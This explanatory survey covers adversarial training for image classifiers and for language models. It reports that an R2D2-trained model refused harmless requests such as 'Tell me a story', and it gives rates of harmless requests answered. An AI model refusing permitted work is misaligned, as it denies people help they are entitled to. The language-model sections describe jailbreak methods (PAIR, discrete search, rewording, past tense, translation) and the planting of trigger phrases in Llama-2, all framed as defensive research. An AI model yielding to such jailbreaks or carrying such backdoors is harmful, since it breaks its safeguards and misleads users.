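Training on examples from fixed networks improved resistance to transferred attacks but reduced resistance to direct ones. Adding a third fixed network improved resistance to transferred attacks only slightly and considerably weakened resistance to direct ones, since the network then saw fewer examples made on its own weights. This suggests that separating the attack from the network being trained matters more than the variety of examples. Training took 280 epochs, compared with 187 for single-step adversarial training.

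Training on examples made with other, fixed networks reduced gradient masking. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss found by an iterative attack on the ordinary network, 7% after single-step adversarial training, and 13% or 18% after training with the fixed networks' examples. The networks trained with these examples were still vulnerable to direct attacks with several steps, and their error rates were similar to those after single-step adversarial training. The method is therefore a partial defence against an attacker who cannot see the weights, and does not replace a thorough search on the current network.

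The choice of fixed networks also matters. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred less well than those made on ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* found the opposite in 2025, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a multi-step attack. Gradient masking may explain the difference, because the adversarially trained networks in the earlier experiments were trained on single-step attacks and had misleading gradients. If so, robust networks without masked gradients could be useful in an ensemble.

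*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which tested adversarial training on five detectors of manipulated images, concludes that using examples from too many networks and attacks can harm training. When the detectors were trained on PGD examples alone, PGD fooled them at most 0.3% of the time, but FGSM still fooled four of the five at least 24% of the time. When they were trained on examples from several networks and attacks, attack success rates were generally low, but remained higher for two combinations of detector and attack.

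## When a harder input no longer deserves its label

Adversarial training and input updating both give the altered input the original's label. That label is correct only if the altered input still shows the same thing. The search for a higher loss does not check this, no matter how many steps it takes or how recent the weights are.

### Two ways to raise the loss

The loss can rise because the network makes a mistake about an unchanged object, or because the object has changed and the network correctly recognizes the change while the stored label stays the same. Both lower the probability the network assigns to the stored label, so neither the loss nor its gradient shows which has happened. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a limit on the perturbation small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

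Suppose someone gradually closes the gaps on the left of a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8. A classifier that always agrees with people might give "3" a probability of 0.99 at the start, 0.5 when the digit is ambiguous and 0.01 at the end. The loss on the stored label "3" rises from 0.01 to 0.69 and then to 4.61, although the classifier has made no mistake. A flawed classifier could have the same loss of 4.61 on an altered digit that everyone still reads as a 3. Training each classifier on its digit with the label "3" would correct the flawed one but teach the good one to read some 8s as 3s.

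### Why a better distance is hard to find

A budget keeps every label correct if it is smaller than the smallest perturbation that would change any training input's true label. Tramèr and colleagues show that such a budget still fails to cover some adversarial examples unless the distance used to measure perturbations matches human judgement. They call a distance "aligned" if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class.

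Without alignment, an input x can be closer to an input x₂ from another class than to an input x₁ from its own class. If the budget is too small to reach x₂, it also excludes x₁, so the network may still misclassify x₁ (excessive sensitivity). If the budget is large enough to reach x₁, it also includes x₂, and training then pushes the network to give x₂ the wrong label (excessive invariance).

An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any input correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Distances based on a network's features, as in the method of Volpi and colleagues, can stay small when only colour changes, but they also reflect that network's mistakes about meaning.

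### Why the problem can grow as training succeeds

An ordinary network is usually vulnerable to many changes that people cannot see, and gradient steps find those first. Adversarial training removes these vulnerabilities, so a later search has to change the input more visibly.

Suppose a shape feature is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and 100 faint features are each 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B. People notice only the shape. An ordinary network that gives every feature a weight of 1 gives a class A input a score of 11. An attack with a max-norm budget of 0.25 lowers this score by 25.25, to −14.25, and the shape accounts for only 0.25 of the drop. A robust network that uses only the shape gives the same input a score of 1, which the attack lowers to 0.75. An attacker can change this network's answer only by moving the shape feature past zero, where people would change their answer too.

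Shafahi and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with PGD-7 and the other with their free algorithm, both with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The attack altered nine test images with a budget of 30, using 50 steps of size 2. The altered images looked like the classes the networks mistook them for. Nobody measured how people would label these nine images, but the resemblance suggests that the gradients of robust networks follow features people recognise.

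Other work that Tramèr and colleagues cite gives a rough idea of when labels become unreliable. Changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, while random noise of the same size doesn't change what the image shows. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well below these sizes, but some defences train at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the resulting networks are already too invariant.

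Without a limit on the total change to an input, the same number of steps could expose mistakes early in training but later change the object so much that its label no longer fits. Plain gradient steps partly limit this because they shrink as the network becomes less sensitive and its gradients get smaller, while sign steps stay the same size.

### What people read in altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured label changes on MNIST, where networks can resist much larger perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to look more like that image, within a limit on the size of the perturbation. In one illustration, the program turns an 8 into a 3 by grouping the differing pixels into clusters and changing only some of the clusters.

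Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. They then compared the networks' answers with the new labels. The adversarially trained network in this table had a max-norm budget of 0.3:

| Permitted change | Digits with a new label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees |
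|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The middle row uses the standard MNIST budget. It is based on only about 21 digits, but the adversarially trained network disagreed with people's labels on all of them. A robustness test that keeps the old labels would count those answers as correct. The automatic search also misses many label changes. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, people changed their answers on 26% at a budget of 0.3 and on 88% at 0.4.

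A network with a mathematical guarantee can still have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test digits would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the true label.

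They also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets were more robust in the usual sense but agreed less with people on the relabelled digits. The networks were also excessively invariant to changes larger than their training budget, though mostly not robust to them. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this harm, because MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits and few images near the boundary between two classes. A network can therefore rely on features that work for the dataset but not for digits in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It is a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general but a fairly good one in MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 per pixel does not change it much. Randomly rotating and shifting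 the training digits before perturbing them brought the networks closer to human judgement, but with large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Hard images and robust overfitting

Even when the label stays correct, the input with the highest loss may not be the best one to train on. In multi-step adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This decline is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and does not depend on a weak search.

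A perturbation can make a label partly wrong before making it completely wrong. A perturbed image of a cat may still show a cat, but less clearly, so a label that gives "cat" a probability of 1 is too confident. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as hidden label noise and argues that it can explain robust overfitting. Replacing the labels copied from the original inputs with corrected versions of the model's own probabilities reduced the overfitting. Wrong labels harm robustness more than ordinary accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), error under attack rose sharply as networks fitted more random labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

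Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, look instead at which original images the network fits. They rank images by their average loss under PGD over all of training, so "hard" here describes the original image, not the number of attack steps. The hardest CIFAR-10 images look unusual, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled.

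ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD on the easiest 10,000 images did not overfit, but those trained on a random 10,000 did. Networks trained on the hardest 10,000 gained almost no robustness on test images, even with other optimisers and up to 600 epochs. In training on the full dataset, the loss on hard images fell mainly late, as robust test error rose.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own ranking, which counts misclassifications:

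| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | PGD training, clean accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images helped ordinary training almost as much as the easy ones did, but they barely helped adversarial training. Lee and colleagues also trained a network without the 5,000 hardest images and then attacked it on those images. Its robust accuracy on them was close to 0%, compared with up to 100% when they were in the training set. Networks trained on the hard images had therefore memorised them, since training on the other images did not help to classify them under attack. Easy images did not show this pattern.

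### Why perturbations make hard images harder

Lee and colleagues prove for a linear model that, under certain conditions, an attack widens the gap between hard and easy examples. For example, in the earlier logistic regression model, the weight gradient has size 0.38 at (1, 1), close to the decision boundary, and 0.02 at (3, 1), far from it. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 increases these sizes to 0.64 and 0.04. The gap grows from 0.36 to 0.60, so the hard example has even more influence on the weight update.

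They also model memorisation directly. Normal examples contain a robust feature that survives the attack. Hard examples lack it but contain a feature that identifies them in the training set and is unreliable on new data. With m normal and n hard examples, adversarial training weights the two features in the ratio m to n, so adding hard examples shifts weight away from the robust feature. In their formula, this shift lowers accuracy on normal examples only if the model has a nonzero constant term. Without one, the shift shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves its sign unchanged. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of harm than the theorem.

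Liu, Huang and colleagues analyse logistic regression with a Euclidean budget. Each group of data has two classes on opposite sides of the decision boundary, at an average distance r from it. For a test group with distance r, the robust error is

P(Z > r · g − ε)

where Z is a standard normal random variable and g is the cosine between the learned weights and the direction that best separates the classes. Training on easier data raises g. Suppose r is 2, and g is 0.9 after training on easy data and 0.6 after training on hard data. Without an attack the errors are 3.6% and 11.5%, a gap of about 8 percentage points. With a budget of 1 they are 21.2% and 42.1%, a gap of about 21 points. The choice of training data therefore matters more under attack, although the gap would shrink again at budgets large enough to defeat both classifiers.

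For nonlinear networks, they study the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. They derive a lower limit on it that increases with

γ = σ² + h² − C

Here σ² measures how unpredictable the labels are in a group of examples, h measures how far the output of a well-fitted network must vary within the budget, and C is the adversarial training loss. Fitting unpredictable examples closely under a large budget therefore makes the network sensitive somewhere. Adversarial training lowers the network's sensitivity at the training inputs, but it can raise its maximum sensitivity when the network memorises hard examples.

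Exact Lipschitz constants are impractical to compute for networks of this size, so Liu, Huang and colleagues estimated upper limits. The estimate was higher after training on the hardest 10,000 images than on the easiest 10,000, by a factor of 39 at a budget of 8/255 and 12 at 2/255. These figures agree with the theory but do not test it directly, because the theorem gives a lower limit and the estimates are upper limits.

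### Reducing the influence of hard images

Simply removing hard images has drawbacks. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 images, robust accuracy rose, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Liu, Huang and colleagues also found that adding harder images still improved robustness if training stopped early enough.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but use less confident labels for the hard ones. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), counts how often the network misclassifies each clean image during the first 90 epochs, then lowers the correct class's probability in the label in proportion to that count. If the hardest image's label gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the label of an image halfway up the difficulty scale gives it 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 equally among the wrong classes.

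They tested the networks with PGD and with A³, a stronger attack that adapts its starting points:

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, A³ | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 56.44% | 51.80% | 52.88% | 35.20% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 56.18% | 52.56% | 55.52% | 40.87% |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 57.20% | 51.99% | 66.20% | 38.44% |
| DPLS | 58.43% | 54.03% | 76.53% | 42.01% |

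On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, DPLS raises accuracy by almost 24 percentage points under PGD but by only 7 under the stronger A³ attack, so most of the gain under PGD is resistance to that one attack. On CIFAR-10, the gain of about 2 points remains under A³, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Smoothing all labels equally adds almost nothing on CIFAR-10 under A³, which suggests that matching the smoothing to the difficulty matters.

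Liu, Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to ATTA, the method that carries perturbations across epochs. Giving less weight to images for which the network assigned the correct class a low probability raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Mixing each label with a running average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.17%. They also point to a method that instead gave more weight to images that PGD quickly caused the network to misclassify. Attacks designed for that method later showed that its networks were not truly robust.

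### Stopping the search early

A developer can also limit how far the search goes on each image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. The method runs PGD until the network misclassifies the input, takes τ more steps, and stops. If the network keeps classifying the input correctly, the search uses all its permitted steps. The search therefore returns a misclassified input with fairly low loss if it finds one, and otherwise a correctly classified input with high loss.

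In the logistic regression example, sign steps of 0.125 lower the margin at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.625, 0.25 and then −0.125. With τ = 0, the search stops at −0.125, where the loss is 0.76. A full search with a budget of 1 would continue to a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running the full search can push examples of one class deep into the region of another. In a small CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD thoroughly mixed the internal representations of two classes, while stopping the search as soon as the network misclassified an example kept them mostly separate. This mixing makes the altered examples hard to fit, even when people could still label them correctly.

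Early stopping also saves computation, especially at first, when one or two steps are often enough to fool the network. The number of steps then grows as the network becomes more robust, so the difficulty rises without a separate schedule. The results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 were as follows, where C&W is an attack that raises the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one:

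| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At a budget of 8/255, early stopping improved clean accuracy by 2 percentage points and left robust accuracy about the same. The larger budget improved robust accuracy by 4 points under PGD but by less than 2 under C&W. Zhang and colleagues also combined early stopping with TRADES, which gave C&W accuracy of 54.29% or 54.36%, depending on the budget, compared with 54.47% for TRADES alone. These comparisons do not include AutoAttack, and the SVHN results above show how much a PGD test can overstate an improvement. The evidence is therefore stronger for better clean accuracy than for better robustness.

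There is also a good argument for a full search, since an attacker can use the worst perturbation. A weak search can miss damaging perturbations, and in an extreme example, some FGSM-trained networks collapse under PGD. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also support searching past the first mistake. Stopping there gave the best clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, and one extra step improved robustness. Beyond about two extra steps, robust accuracy levelled off while clean accuracy continued to fall.

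Unlike FGSM, early-stopped PGD shortens the search only after the model misclassifies the input, which is probably why a moderately early stop can preserve robustness when a generally weak search does not.

### Lowering the loss instead

Reversing the sign of each input step makes inputs easier. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, use this to protect personal photographs from people who would train networks on them without permission. Their algorithm alternates between a few ordinary weight updates and a round of PGD on each image, with a budget of 8/255. Both reduce the same loss, and the algorithm stops when the network makes almost no errors on the altered images.

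A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images was 19.93% accurate on clean test images, compared with 94.77% after training on the originals. Using one shared perturbation for each class reduced accuracy further, to 16.42%. The altered images look unchanged to people and their labels are correct, but the network learns little from them that helps it classify clean images.

This is partly because a low loss produces a small weight update. In the logistic regression model, changing each number in the input (1, 1) by 0.25 to lower the loss gives (1.25, 0.75). The loss there is 0.16, and the size of the weight gradient is 0.22, compared with 0.38 at the original input and 0.64 at the FGSM input. The easier input therefore changes the weights about a third as much as the FGSM input.

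But a new network starts with a high loss on every image, so small weight updates cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the perturbations add a faint pattern, absent from clean images, at a strength of 0.25 in class A and −0.25 in class B. A new network can lower its loss by learning this pattern. Little error then remains to make it learn the objects, and it cannot use the pattern to classify clean images. Huang and colleagues give this kind of explanation for perturbations shared by a class. For perturbations made separately for each image, they emphasise that images with almost no error contribute little to learning.

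A low loss means that the current network can already predict the label, possibly by a method that fails on other images. A high loss does not guarantee that an input is useful for training. When developers select hard examples from real data, for instance, a photograph can have a high loss because its label is wrong. An input is valuable for training when the network can reduce its loss only by learning something that also holds for new inputs.

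A network can still learn from clean images when they are mixed with altered ones. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the training set, a network trained on the whole set reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for one trained on only the clean 20%, so the altered images added little. When the researchers altered only the bird images, the network mostly failed on birds but still recognised the other classes.

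Training on the loss-raising images that Fowl and colleagues made for a fixed network cut clean accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 19.85% for images made with the loss-lowering method. Loss-lowering images leave the network close to guessing because the pattern it learned is missing from clean images. With loss-raising images, the network learns a reversed pattern that leads it to the wrong class. Huang and colleagues had reported that loss-raising changes made separately for each image did not prevent learning, but they used 20 PGD steps where Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may explain part of the disagreement.

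Adversarial training recovers much of the accuracy lost to the loss-lowering changes, because it teaches the network to ignore the faint pattern they add. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, clean accuracy rose to about 79% with adversarial training, compared with at most 58.51% with the data augmentation methods they tried. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirms that gradient ascent can still raise the loss considerably on the protected images. It therefore designs perturbations that keep the loss low even after an attack, by running a loss-raising search inside the loss-lowering one.

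## Text and other inputs that gradients cannot move directly

Updating an input with gradients requires an input that can change by a small amount. Text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so token 500 need not be closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 9,000, and there is no token 500.1. The same problem arises with other categorical inputs, such as blood type in a medical record.

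The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Everything after that is continuous, so backpropagation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding, but not with respect to the token.

### A hard embedding that matches no word

Suppose the earlier two-input classifier, with weights (2, −1), judges one-word film reviews, and a positive score means that the review is favourable. Its vocabulary has three words:

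| Input | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Margin for "favourable" | Loss for "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.313 |
| "good" after a gradient step of length 0.25 | (0.776, 1.112) | 0.25 | 0.441 | 0.497 |
| "fine" | (0.25, 1.25) | 0.79 | −0.75 | 1.137 |
| "bad" | (−1, 1) | 2 | −3 | 3.049 |

The gradient step raises the loss by more than half, but no word has the resulting embedding. The nearest word is still "good", so converting the embedding back to text undoes the step. The nearest word would become "fine" only if the step were longer than about 0.4.

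The model makes a real mistake on the review with the word "fine", classifying it as unfavourable when it is favourable. An embedding budget of 0.25 is too small to reach that word. The word "bad" gives an even higher loss, but only because the label "favourable" no longer fits the review.

PGD can update embeddings exactly as it updates pixels, but the model is then trained on the worst embedding within the perturbation budget, which may be one that no text can produce. Someone typing text can also produce embeddings far outside that budget. Developers can still perturb embeddings, perturb the model's internal activations instead, or use the gradient only to choose which text substitutions to try.

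### Ranking real substitutions

Replacing a word's embedding e with another word's embedding e′ changes the loss by approximately g · (e′ − e), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. One backward pass provides g at every position in the text, so ranking the whole vocabulary takes little computation. In the example, the estimated increases are 0.47 for "fine" and 1.08 for "bad", while the true increases are 0.82 and 2.74. The approximation ranks the two words correctly but underestimates both increases.

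In a deep network even the ranking can be wrong, because a substitution moves the input far from its starting point and the gradient describes the model only near that point. The search therefore uses the ranking to make a shortlist, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. The result is always real text, but running the model on each candidate takes a lot of computation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted the passes in R2D2, a method that trains language models on the results of such a search. Making one training example took 2,565 forward passes and only 5 backward passes. To limit this computation, R2D2 updates its adversarial text only once every several training steps, so the text can be out of date when the model trains on it.

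### Hard inputs written by people

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, combined this kind of ranking with human judgement in a 2022 project. Its classifier took three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and was supposed to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, using a tool that showed which tokens had the largest gradients and suggested substitutes. They could write anything, with no perturbation budget, so people judged whether each label was right instead of relying on a distance limit.

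Adversarial training on several thousand such passages raised the time a contractor with the tool needed to find a failure in the classifier from 13 minutes to 26. On ordinary story continuations, the estimated failure rate was 0.003% before training and 0.002% after, a difference well within the uncertainty. The filter did little harm to story quality. It rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but raters preferred the unfiltered ones only about 51% of the time.

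With the tool, each failure initially cost about $8 to find, compared with about $10,000 by labelling random samples until one was a failure. This comparison overstates the tool's benefit, since people without it would also find failures more cheaply than random sampling. In a follow-up experiment, the tool made contractors about twice as fast at finding failures.

Doubling the attacker's effort is a modest gain, and Redwood later said its first account had been too positive. The researchers attributed the result partly to scale, since they had only 4,900 labels from the tool-assisted attacks for a classifier with 304 million weights.

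### Perturbing word embeddings

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed embeddings to make language models more accurate on ordinary text, not to defend against attackers. They called the perturbed embeddings "virtual" adversarial examples. Their algorithm starts at a random point near the original embeddings and takes K gradient steps, keeping the perturbation within a size limit. It averages the weight gradients from the K backward passes and updates the weights once, so it needs K forward-backward passes where PGD-K training needs K + 1. Unlike the free algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, it keeps the weights fixed during the search. The model trains on the average loss along the path instead of only on the hardest point found.

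On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, this raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. Even small gains are notable because adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only against perturbed embeddings. They argued that an attacker who can change embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one who can change only text. This is true if the budget contains the embedding of every substitute a text attacker might use, but the budget in the three-word example excludes the embedding of "fine".

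Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested the method against attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. They trained BERT to classify news articles (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB). They also tried a version called FreeLB++, which takes more steps and has no projection. The perturbation can then grow up to the number of steps times the length of each step. The table gives accuracy on clean text and under two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack:

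| Training | News, clean | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, clean | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Real adversarial text added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

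Some of the robustness to embedding changes therefore carries over to text. Larger perturbations helped in three of the four tests, which fits the idea that small ones don't reach the words an attacker would use. FreeLB++ also beat training on real adversarial text in three of the four tests. With too many steps, however, both clean and robust accuracy fell, and Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed inputs no longer resembled the originals.

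FreeLB is still in use, but it slows training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging logical arguments that used FreeLB with a small model. The developers dropped FreeLB for the larger model because a simpler consistency penalty had given the same score without multiplying the training time.

### Teaching language models to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get around the refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding perturbations to make models harder to jailbreak. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts with harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. It takes ten gradient steps on each request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. It then updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The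 two updates therefore optimize different losses, as in the method of Robey and colleagues for image classifiers.

This objective alone could teach a model to refuse everything, so CAT also trains on ordinary conversations. A variant called CAPO instead discourages large departures from the original model. The perturbation to each token's embedding is at most a tenth of the average embedding's size.

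Perturbing one example takes 20 forward and backward passes, and R2D2 needs about 128 times as many. A weight update on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2. Over the whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 harmful requests. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. It succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain.

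The loss under embedding attacks also predicted the loss under a discrete search, with a correlation of 0.99. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the models were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four.

Both CAT and R2D2 slightly reduced scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The R2D2 model also refused many harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands too. Standard tests can miss these refusals because they often leave out the formatting that marks a conversation.

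*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports larger losses in the quality of ordinary answers. Fu and Wang measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. After CAT, this rate fell from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B and from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training models of this size took only 13 to 17 minutes.

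Their own version adds a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. For Vicuna-7B, it kept the preference rate at 65%, compared with 37% for CAT, though a discrete search succeeded slightly more often (16.4% against 12.6%). But they also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it has in CAT, and changing the strength of the new penalty had little consistent effect, so the lower weight may explain much of the improvement.

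### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model. It runs the text through the first few layers, changes the resulting activations along their gradient, and trains the model to give the right output anyway. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there can trigger a failure that would be hard to find by searching through text. Some of the perturbed activations cannot arise from any input. Casper and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because the model may learn to resist failures that nobody has yet found a prompt for.

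They tested the method on Redwood's injury task, perturbing the third of 24 layers in a text classifier. Against the attacks people had written for Redwood, it improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance by only 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did. They also planted trigger phrases in Llama-2-7B-chat that made it produce nonsense, then tried to remove this behaviour without using the triggers. Activation perturbations worked better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods strengthened the response to the triggers. The results depended heavily on which layer was perturbed, and the size of a perturbation had no clear meaning. They did not test jailbreaks.

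Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did. They perturbed both the embeddings and four internal layers to make a particular harmful answer more likely. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, where MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and the other columns are attack success rates:

| Training | MMLU | PAIR | Start of the answer supplied | Discrete search |
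|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With both kinds of perturbation | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Training with the perturbations reduced the success of every attack and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. It used 9 times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many on Llama-2. The difference in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues could still manually find prompts that got around the refusals.

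### How much robustness carries over to text

Average success rates can hide weaknesses, since an attacker needs only one method that works. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a request as broken if any of seven text attacks succeeds, one of which is asking directly. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Discrete search succeeds | Persuasive rewording succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
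|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Activation perturbations | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Reworded text alone | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT made the model resist discrete search almost completely, but at least one attack still worked on 70% of requests. R2D2, which trains on real text, stopped the kind of search it trained on but left the model vulnerable to rewording. Training on reworded text protected the model against rewording but not against that search. The activation result also depends on the training recipe. In the version shown, accuracy on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. A second version answered 93.2% of the harmless requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of the harmful ones.

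MixAT first rewords a request as real text and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. The rewording changes the input more than a small gradient step can, and the gradient steps then explore nearby embeddings. Training takes about as much compute as CAT. Adding examples from discrete search reduced the overall attack success rate to 7.5%, but training then took 8 times as much compute.

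Why embedding perturbations protect against text attacks at all is only partly understood. Fu and Wang study a simplified linear model that reads N worked examples in its prompt, of which an attacker can change M by up to ρ each. They prove that its error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the embedding budget in training, the σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε lowers this limit. But the examples in the prompt are themselves continuous vectors, so the theorem does not cover the jump from one word to another. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding from 2025, that training against added text of one length can protect against attacks with quadratically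 longer additions.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people write. Their method uses a second language model to generate varied prompts, then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. This made models considerably more robust than earlier methods did. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still cites the computation needed to search through real text as the reason for using embeddings.

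The same difficulty makes these defences hard to evaluate. On images, automated gradient attacks find harder inputs than people do, so withstanding them is evidence of robustness. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) points out that people still outperform automated searches at finding such inputs for language models, and that the first tests of some language model defences overestimated robustness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Carlini's observation that it is unclear how anyone would check whether a language model had become robust to jailbreaks.
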